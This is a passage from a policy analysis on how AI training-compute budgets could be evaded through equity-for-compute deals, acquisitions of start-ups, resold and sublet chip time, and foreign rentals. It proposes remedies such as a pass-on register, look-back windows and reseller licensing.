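| Cash that P has just invested | $2 billion | Nothing | 18 |
| Notes that fall due in later years | $2 billion | Nothing yet | 18 |

At $2 an hour, 10 units cost $1.12 billion. If the law set the limit at that amount, Lab A could negotiate $1 an hour, give P shares to make up the difference, and train with 20 units. This would not work against a limit on operations, because the price does not change how many operations the chips perform.

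Deferred payment is already in use. Under an agreement that Rijo describes, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, and Anthropic can't draw on them for cash. A regulator that counted only payments would count nothing while the chips were running, and then a large payment years later.

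Guarantees lower the cost of compute but don't appear on the invoice. In the AI XPV deal, lenders charge 5.75% on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on a smaller amount without that support. The difference would come to $660 million a year on the $24 billion, enough to rent chips for about 6 units. Epoch AI cautions that this is an upper bound on the guarantee's value, because the supported lenders also get repaid first.

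Even when no compute is exchanged for shares, money is only a rough measure of compute. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but a leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of that year, measured in power, at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, its growth may have come late in the year, or the companies may have counted differently. If cheaper chips were the explanation, the same dollar limit would have allowed Anthropic considerably more compute than OpenAI.

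A regulator could ignore the invoice and value compute at market prices, as an early version of New York's RAISE Act did. This would work for H100s, which many companies rent out. It would be harder for the custom chips that Google and Amazon supply to Anthropic, especially because Anthropic has blacked out the prices in its published chip contracts. The regulator also could not safely add the value of the shares back to the invoice, because the companies may not agree on that value. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. At $2 an hour, that difference would buy about 140 units.

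Payment in shares also makes limits counted in operations harder to check. If P and Lab A both left 8 units out of their reports, an auditor could normally look for a payment of around $900 million, but there would be no such payment if Lab A had used credits. The auditor would have to look for newly issued shares instead, and public records are patchy. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings from 2026 and counted 18 supply and investment relationships, of which both sides named only four. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but its prospectus doesn't mention Akamai by name. The regulator should therefore require developers to file the actual contracts, including any that give a supplier shares, notes or options.

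### Buying a model that someone else trained

The investor can also be a developer that has reached its limit, rather than a supplier. Suppose Lab A has used its 10 units by September. E, a start-up with a good team and little money, has used none. Lab A pays E $900 million for a minority stake and an option to buy the rest. E spends the money on 8 units of training at P, in its own name and within its own limit. In January, Lab A exercises the option and owns a model whose training compute was never counted in Lab A's account.

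Under a simple customer rule, nobody has broken the law. A test of common control wouldn't link the two companies until January, and a test of shared staff might not link them either, because E has its own researchers. Even a suspicious regulator would struggle to prove the case, since large companies often invest in start-ups and later buy them for ordinary reasons.

SpaceX's deal with Cursor followed the same sequence, though no training budget was in force and nothing suggests that SpaceX was trying to avoid a future one. The amount of compute may have been modest at first. SiliconANGLE cites a Business Insider report that Cursor would get tens of thousands of chips to train a coding model called Composer 2.5. Twenty thousand H100s, running at a quarter of their rated speed from late April until the purchase closed in mid-August, would do about 1 unit of work. But PulseAugur's *Completely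 New Cursor Model with SpaceX Coming Soon* quotes Cursor's plan to train a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI unit, using "10x more total compute".

Under a customer rule, the companies could have argued that Cursor was the customer for all of this compute until 14 August. The rule would then have charged the compute to Cursor, which SpaceX already had the right to buy.

Lab A might not need to buy E. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a rival AI developer, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company. A rule that applied only when one company bought another would not cover a deal like this.

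### Rules for buyers and the cost to investors

The most direct remedy is to count the acquired company's recent training against the buyer's limit. Lab A would then have 18 units on the day it bought E, 8 more than the limit. The law could block the purchase until Lab A had room under its limit, or allow it and deduct the excess from the following year's allowance. Deducting the excess would leave Lab A 2 units for its second year, so the total over the two years, including E's 8, would be 20 units, the same as without E.

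Lab A could wait until E's training was too old to count. If the law looked back 12 months, Lab A could buy E 13 months after the training ended, and none of that compute would count towards its budget. The model would have aged by then, but perhaps not enough to deter Lab A. Seferis and Fist, in their work on divided training runs, assume that a developer won't wait more than about 18 months for a model. A look-back of 18 months or slightly longer would therefore make waiting unattractive, even if the budget ran for only a year.

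The carry-over should also apply to licences and sales of models, or Lab A could avoid it by acquiring the weights without E's company. E's own charge should remain after the sale. But if both companies are charged, an 8-unit model uses 16 units of allowance, which is hard on a start-up that trained a model at its own risk and found a buyer afterwards. It would be fairer to charge both only if the buyer had paid for the training, supplied the compute or held an option before the training ended.

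Alternatively, the regulator could charge Lab A as soon as E starts to train, because Lab A has both funded the compute and secured the right to the result. This rule would have applied to the deal in September instead of January, when E's model already existed. It would also have settled SpaceX's position in April. If the option expired unused, the regulator could remove the charge from the period in which E did the training, but it shouldn't give Lab A extra units later. Otherwise, a company could save up allowance by signing options it never meant to use.

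The main objection to all of these rules is that they would deter ordinary investment. For example, Cursor lacked the compute to train the larger models it wanted, and SpaceX had chips and wanted a share in Cursor's success. A start-up's investors often hope that a large company will buy it. If every large buyer had to give up allowance as well as pay the purchase price, the start-up would be worth less to all of them, and fewer investors would fund it. An ownership-share rule could also make suppliers sell stakes they bought years before the law existed.

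The burden would fall mostly on deals where the investor does a lot of training itself. A bank or pension fund could invest as before, and so could a supplier with enough allowance left to cover the extra compute easily. The effect would be greatest when a developer near its limit wanted to fund another developer, which is also when avoidance is most likely.

A law could exempt most other investments. The exemption might cover an investor that owns less than 20% of a developer, can't order or block its training, has no option to buy it, and gets its models on the same terms as other customers. Amazon's capped, non-voting stake in Anthropic would probably qualify, depending on what its unpublished terms allow. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI and SpaceX's option to buy Cursor would not. The exemption would create a new threshold at 20%, but crossing it would add much less to an investor's total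 than crossing the threshold for control. In the example, P's total would rise from 6 units to 9.6 instead of to 24.

Large developers could also replace some of an investor's money with debt. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of borrowing for Anthropic's plan to build its own computing infrastructure, and lenders supplied $4.5 billion of it without Broadcom's support. A small company would find it harder to borrow on this scale. A further exemption for the first unit that a start-up trains with an investor's compute would let many start-ups build a first model before the investor had to give up any allowance. The law would have to limit each investor to one or two exempt start-ups at a time, because otherwise a lab could fund ten and buy whichever produced the best model.

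## Resold and subleased compute

Lab B rents 8 units of training from R, which rents the chips from P, so Lab B never deals with P. R is both P's customer and Lab B's provider, and a law that doesn't account for this will either count Lab B's training twice or charge it to the wrong company.

### What each company in the chain knows

One such chain ran from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, through Microsoft to OpenAI. CNBC reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had signed a contract with CoreWeave that could be worth billions, and one of CNBC's sources said the aim was to give OpenAI enough computing power. Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to its prospectus. The companies haven't published how much of the capacity Microsoft rented went to OpenAI, or how much of its share OpenAI used for training.

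In March 2025, OpenAI signed its own contract with CoreWeave, worth up to $11.9 billion. A rule that charged only the first buyer would have charged Microsoft for any training under the earlier arrangement and OpenAI for training under the new one, even if the chips were the same.

In the running example, each company has part of the information that a regulator needs.

| | P | R | Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
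| Hours of chip use | Yes | Yes, from P's bill | Yes |
| Power use and network traffic | Yes | Only if P shares it | In part |
| Who rents from R | Only if R discloses it | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a job is training | Can often infer it | May have only Lab B's word | Yes |

When compute is resold, the provider that runs the machines has the best measurements of how much was used, but it may not know that the lab using them exists. The reseller knows the lab but may never operate the machines. To charge the right amount of compute to the right company, a regulator has to match the provider's measurements to the reseller's customer list.

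Rental marketplaces make this harder. On Vast.ai, for example, anyone with suitable machines can list them, and customers rent them by the hour. The marketplace may be the only company that knows both who owns a machine and who is renting it. Scattered machines are a poor substitute for one large cluster for training a frontier model, but they can run small experiments and generate training data.

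### Sixteen units or none

If the law charges every company that sells training compute, P is charged for Lab B's 8 units because it sold them to R, and R is charged for the same 8 because it sold them to Lab B. The 8 units are then counted as 16, and another reseller would make it 24. A law can avoid this by charging only the company that owns the chips while they run. Earlier sales of the chips, from a chip-maker to a distributor to P, then don't affect the count.

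A customer rule that charges only the first buyer has the opposite problem. It charges R for 8 units and Lab B for none. R does no training, so it loses nothing by using up its allowance. Lab B can then rent another 10 units directly from P and use 18 that year, without either company exceeding its limit of 10.

Economists also have to avoid double counting when they measure gross domestic product, so they add up only the value that each company adds. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes data-centre computing as partly an intermediate input, which other companies buy to produce something else. A training budget can avoid double counting in much the same way, by subtracting the compute that a company resells.

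### Passing the charge on

Under a *pass-on rule*, the register first charges all training to the company that owns the chips. That company can remove units from its account only by naming a registered buyer that accepts them. A buyer that resells the compute can pass the charge on in the same way. Any units that nobody accepts stay with the seller.

**A company's balance = training on its own chips + units it accepts from sellers − units its buyers accept**

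P starts with 36 units, and its customers accept 30, which leaves P with 6. R accepts 8 and passes on 8, so its balance is zero. Lab B ends with 8. Each transfer adds to one account what it takes from another, so the balances still total 36, however many resellers are involved.

| What happens to Lab B's 8 units | P's balance | R's balance | Lab B's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and Lab B both accept | 6 | 0 | 8 |
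| Lab B is unregistered | 6 | 8 | No account |
| R is unregistered | 14 | No account | 0 |
| R accepts, then dissolves without naming a buyer | 6 | 8, on a closed account | 0 |

When everyone registers, the result is the same as under a customer rule that reaches the real user. If someone in the chain does not register, the charge stays with the last seller that the regulator can identify. If R is unregistered, P goes 4 units over its limit, so P has a strong reason to refuse unregistered customers.

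R has a much weaker reason to refuse Lab B. If Lab B is unregistered, the 8 units stay charged to R, but R is still 2 units below its limit and has no other use for the allowance. Each new reseller could supply 10 uncounted units a year this way. Microsoft, by contrast, trains its own models, so it would want OpenAI to accept the charge.

The law could fix this by giving companies that only resell compute no training allowance. R's balance would have to return to zero, so keeping any of Lab B's units would break the limit. A company that does train shouldn't be able to make an otherwise illegal sale legal by keeping the charge. If it could, Lab A could use up its own 10 units and then rent more from a company willing to keep the charge.

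The register should record chip-hours as well as operations, because R may not know how many of those hours Lab B spends on training. R could pass on the 448 million H100-hours behind the 8 units, and Lab B would then declare how it used them, with P's measurements as a check. If R made the declaration instead, it could describe the whole contract as inference before Lab B had run anything.

### When the reseller disappears

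The last row of the table is the hardest case. R accepts the charge for 8 units in January, rents the chips to Lab B without naming it, and dissolves in March. P has properly removed the units from its account and Lab B still has its full allowance, so the regulator's only charge for the 8 units is against a company that no longer exists.

Value-added tax has a version of this called *missing-trader fraud*. A business normally charges the tax on its sales, subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases, and pays the difference to the government. A fraudulent trader might import phones without paying the tax, sell them for €100 plus €20 of tax, and disappear with the €20. The buyer can still claim the €20 back from the government. If the buyer exports the phones, another trader can import them and repeat the fraud.

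This kind of fraud works best with goods that are valuable and quick to trade. Europol estimated in December 2009 that such fraud in European carbon allowances had cost taxpayers about €5 billion in 18 months. Compute contracts can also change hands electronically within minutes, but a chip-hour can be used only once, so the same 8 units can't circulate repeatedly. The chips also stay in P's building, and P can stop the job.

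Given that last difference, the simplest remedy may be for P to refuse to start a job until a registered company at the end of the chain has accepted the charge. R would never hold the units, so it couldn't disappear with them. Britain took a similar approach to tax fraud in June 2007, when it made business buyers of mobile phones and computer chips account for the tax themselves instead of paying it to the seller.

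R could still name a dormant company that accepts the charge for a fee while Lab B uses the chips. The register could make this harder by issuing the machines' access codes directly to the company that accepts the charge. The dormant company could still give the codes to Lab B, but an inspector could then ask why a company with no researchers had run a large training job.

Deposits would help where such checks fail, but they would have to be large. Eight units of chip time cost about $900 million at $2 an hour. If a lab at its limit would pay double for uncounted training, R could make another $900 million by disappearing, and a much smaller deposit might not deter R. The cost to an honest reseller depends on how long the register holds the deposit. At 8% interest, a $900 million deposit costs about $200,000 a day, or $18 million over three months. The register should therefore return the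 deposit as soon as the final user's identity has been confirmed.

Another remedy is to return the charge to P if R disappears. P would then be at 14 units and would probably investigate R thoroughly before renting to it. But P could lose its own training allowance because of a fraud it had no part in, and it might respond by refusing to deal with small resellers. British tax law has a milder rule that can make traders in phones and computer equipment liable for tax unpaid elsewhere in the chain, but only if they had reasonable grounds to suspect it would go unpaid.

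American export controls use a similar test for chips. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers are responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products only if they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Warning signs create a duty to ask questions. Foreign resellers are liable too, but the United States may need another government's help to see their records or arrest anyone.

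Avellar and Grunewald think it is infeasible to trace every chip through these sales because, although there are only a few major distributors, there are many scattered small resellers. Licensing could keep the market for resold training time from becoming as hard to trace. A regulator could check each reseller's owners, require a deposit, and keep a copy of its customer records outside the company. If R dissolved, the regulator could still use those records to find Lab B and charge it. For most resellers, a licence and an access check before each large job seem better than charging P for every fraud.

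### Chinese companies and rented chips

Most of the evidence on how companies use intermediaries to rent chips they can't buy comes from cases involving American export controls. Some of the best-documented cases were small and apparently legal. In August 2024, Reuters found a public tender document showing that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, bought through an intermediary, Yunda Technology. At $2 an hour, that would pay for about a four-thousandth of a unit, far too little to matter for a training budget.

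A larger case involved INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia. Nvidia had supplied the chips to Aivres, a server maker, which sold the servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. INF Tech was Indosat's customer. At a quarter of their rated speed, the chips could do a little under 1 unit of work a year. This deal also appears to have been legal at the time.

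The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore company with past links to Chinese state investment, is weaker. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that the company sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Those suspicions don't establish that it broke the law, and selling access did not in itself violate the export rules of the time.

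BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, narrowed this freedom in May 2025 with guidance on chips used to train AI models. It warned that exporters might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew the company would use them to train models for customers based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or certain military-intelligence purposes. Avellar and Grunewald note that Americans who provide training services for such purposes may need a licence too. The guidance did not cover a Chinese company that trained an ordinary chatbot on rented chips.

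In January 2026, the department set new conditions for licences to export certain AI chips (Federal Register, 2026). Applicants must now list remote users in China and seven other places, along with remote users whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The company that receives the chips must also screen its users. This is a useful precedent for the pass-on rule, but the list shows only who is expected to use the chips before they arrive, and applying a training budget requires knowing who actually uses them each time they run.

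The remote-access rule of November 2026 also covers commercial training. It applies to compute that a data centre provides "to or for" a company based in China or another listed country. The word "for" should make it harder to avoid the rule by putting a reseller between the data centre and the user. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be around seven times the threshold.

According to Morrison Foerster, the export rule also binds a company that now holds the chips but had no part in the original sale. The pass-on rule would similarly keep a charge attached to chip time through every resale. But the export rule depends on what a company knows, whereas P would keep an unclaimed charge whether or not it knew about Lab B. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "significant but contestable", so the legal status of past rentals may remain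 in dispute.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit power to control remote access that threatens national security or foreign policy. It was still before Congress in July and will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. It would still add to the November rule, which controls chips that someone exports or transfers abroad and so appears not to cover rentals from data centres inside the United States.

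A government could also look for unusual patterns in total rentals. Heim and Egan suggested in 2023 that cloud companies report every six months how much compute they supply to each region, partly to detect customers that were splitting up their work. But if R were in Singapore and Lab B in China, P's figures would show only a sale to Singapore. Under the pass-on rule, the charge would stay with P unless R named Lab B, even if the regulator had no authority over R or Lab B.

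### Reserved and sublet capacity

Companies often pay for chips they don't use. Carpinelli and colleagues describe two common ways to buy cloud computing. Customers can pay published hourly prices, or negotiate a contract that commits them to a minimum spend and may reserve machines for them alone.

Suppose Lab B reserves 448 million H100-hours, enough for its 8 units, but uses only 336 million, or 6 units. If the law charged it for the reservation, it would lose 8 units of allowance and have an incentive to fill the idle hours with low-value training. Charging for actual use avoids this. The register could hold 8 units when Lab B makes the reservation and release 2 once P confirms that the chips were idle. P can check this fairly easily because an idle chip uses much less power than one training a model.

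Lab B might instead sublet the spare hours. San Francisco Compute, a marketplace for chip time, began this way. Its founders needed a cluster for a short time but could find only year-long contracts, so they sublet the remaining time. Under the pass-on rule, Lab B becomes a seller for the hours it sublets. If a registered start-up uses them for 2 units of training, Lab B's balance stays at 6 if the start-up accepts the charge and rises to 8 if it doesn't.

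Small sublets need an exception, because many buyers could not accept a charge if the register ignores accounts below 0.1 units a year. But Lab B could then divide its spare 2 units into 40 lots of 0.05 units, each worth about $5.6 million, and sell them to 40 companies that all work for Lab A. The rules could let a marketplace remove small lots from the seller's account if it identified each buyer, added up all of that buyer's purchases, and gave the regulator access to the list. The regulator could then check whether the buyers shared owners or passed models to one another.

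### Nvidia and its customers' customers

In July 2026, Nvidia introduced its AI Compute Partnership to help smaller cloud companies raise money. It agreed to rent back capacity they couldn't sell in return for a share of their revenue. This arrangement became a subject of dispute in August, when The Wall Street Journal reported on it. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) relays unnamed people's claims that Nvidia had told some cloud companies to rent only to customers it approved. Nvidia also reportedly preferred them to spread the capacity among several smaller AI firms rather than rent it all to one large buyer.

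Some cloud companies reportedly objected that they should be free to choose their own customers, and some Nvidia employees worried about antitrust law. The Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals. Nvidia denied this, saying the new business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* notes that the Journal's report didn't establish that Nvidia had abandoned the programme. In its statement, Nvidia confirmed that the programme exists but didn't say whether it required approval of customers.

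Under a training budget, Nvidia would not be charged for rented-back chips it left idle. It would be charged for those it used to train its own models, and would have to pass on the charge for any it rented to somebody else. Nvidia shouldn't be charged for customers' training just because it has a right to approve them, since it neither orders the training nor receives the model. But that right could give Nvidia an unusually complete list of who was renting chips from many different cloud companies. A regulator might ask for that list, but it shouldn't let Nvidia run the register, because Nvidia has invested in some of the developers whose rivals would be on it.

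*Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a November Financial Times report, citing five unnamed people, that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia reportedly gave the instruction verbally and applied it only to new contracts. It neither confirmed nor denied the report.

Resale could defeat a 49% limit on the share of compute sold to Chinese firms if each company counted only its direct customers. Suppose a cloud company sells 49% of its capacity to Chinese firms and the other 51% to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller then sells 49% of what it bought to Chinese firms. Both companies are within the limit, but Chinese firms have about 74% of the original capacity. To enforce the limit, Nvidia would need to know who the reseller's customers were and whether any of them were reselling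 too.
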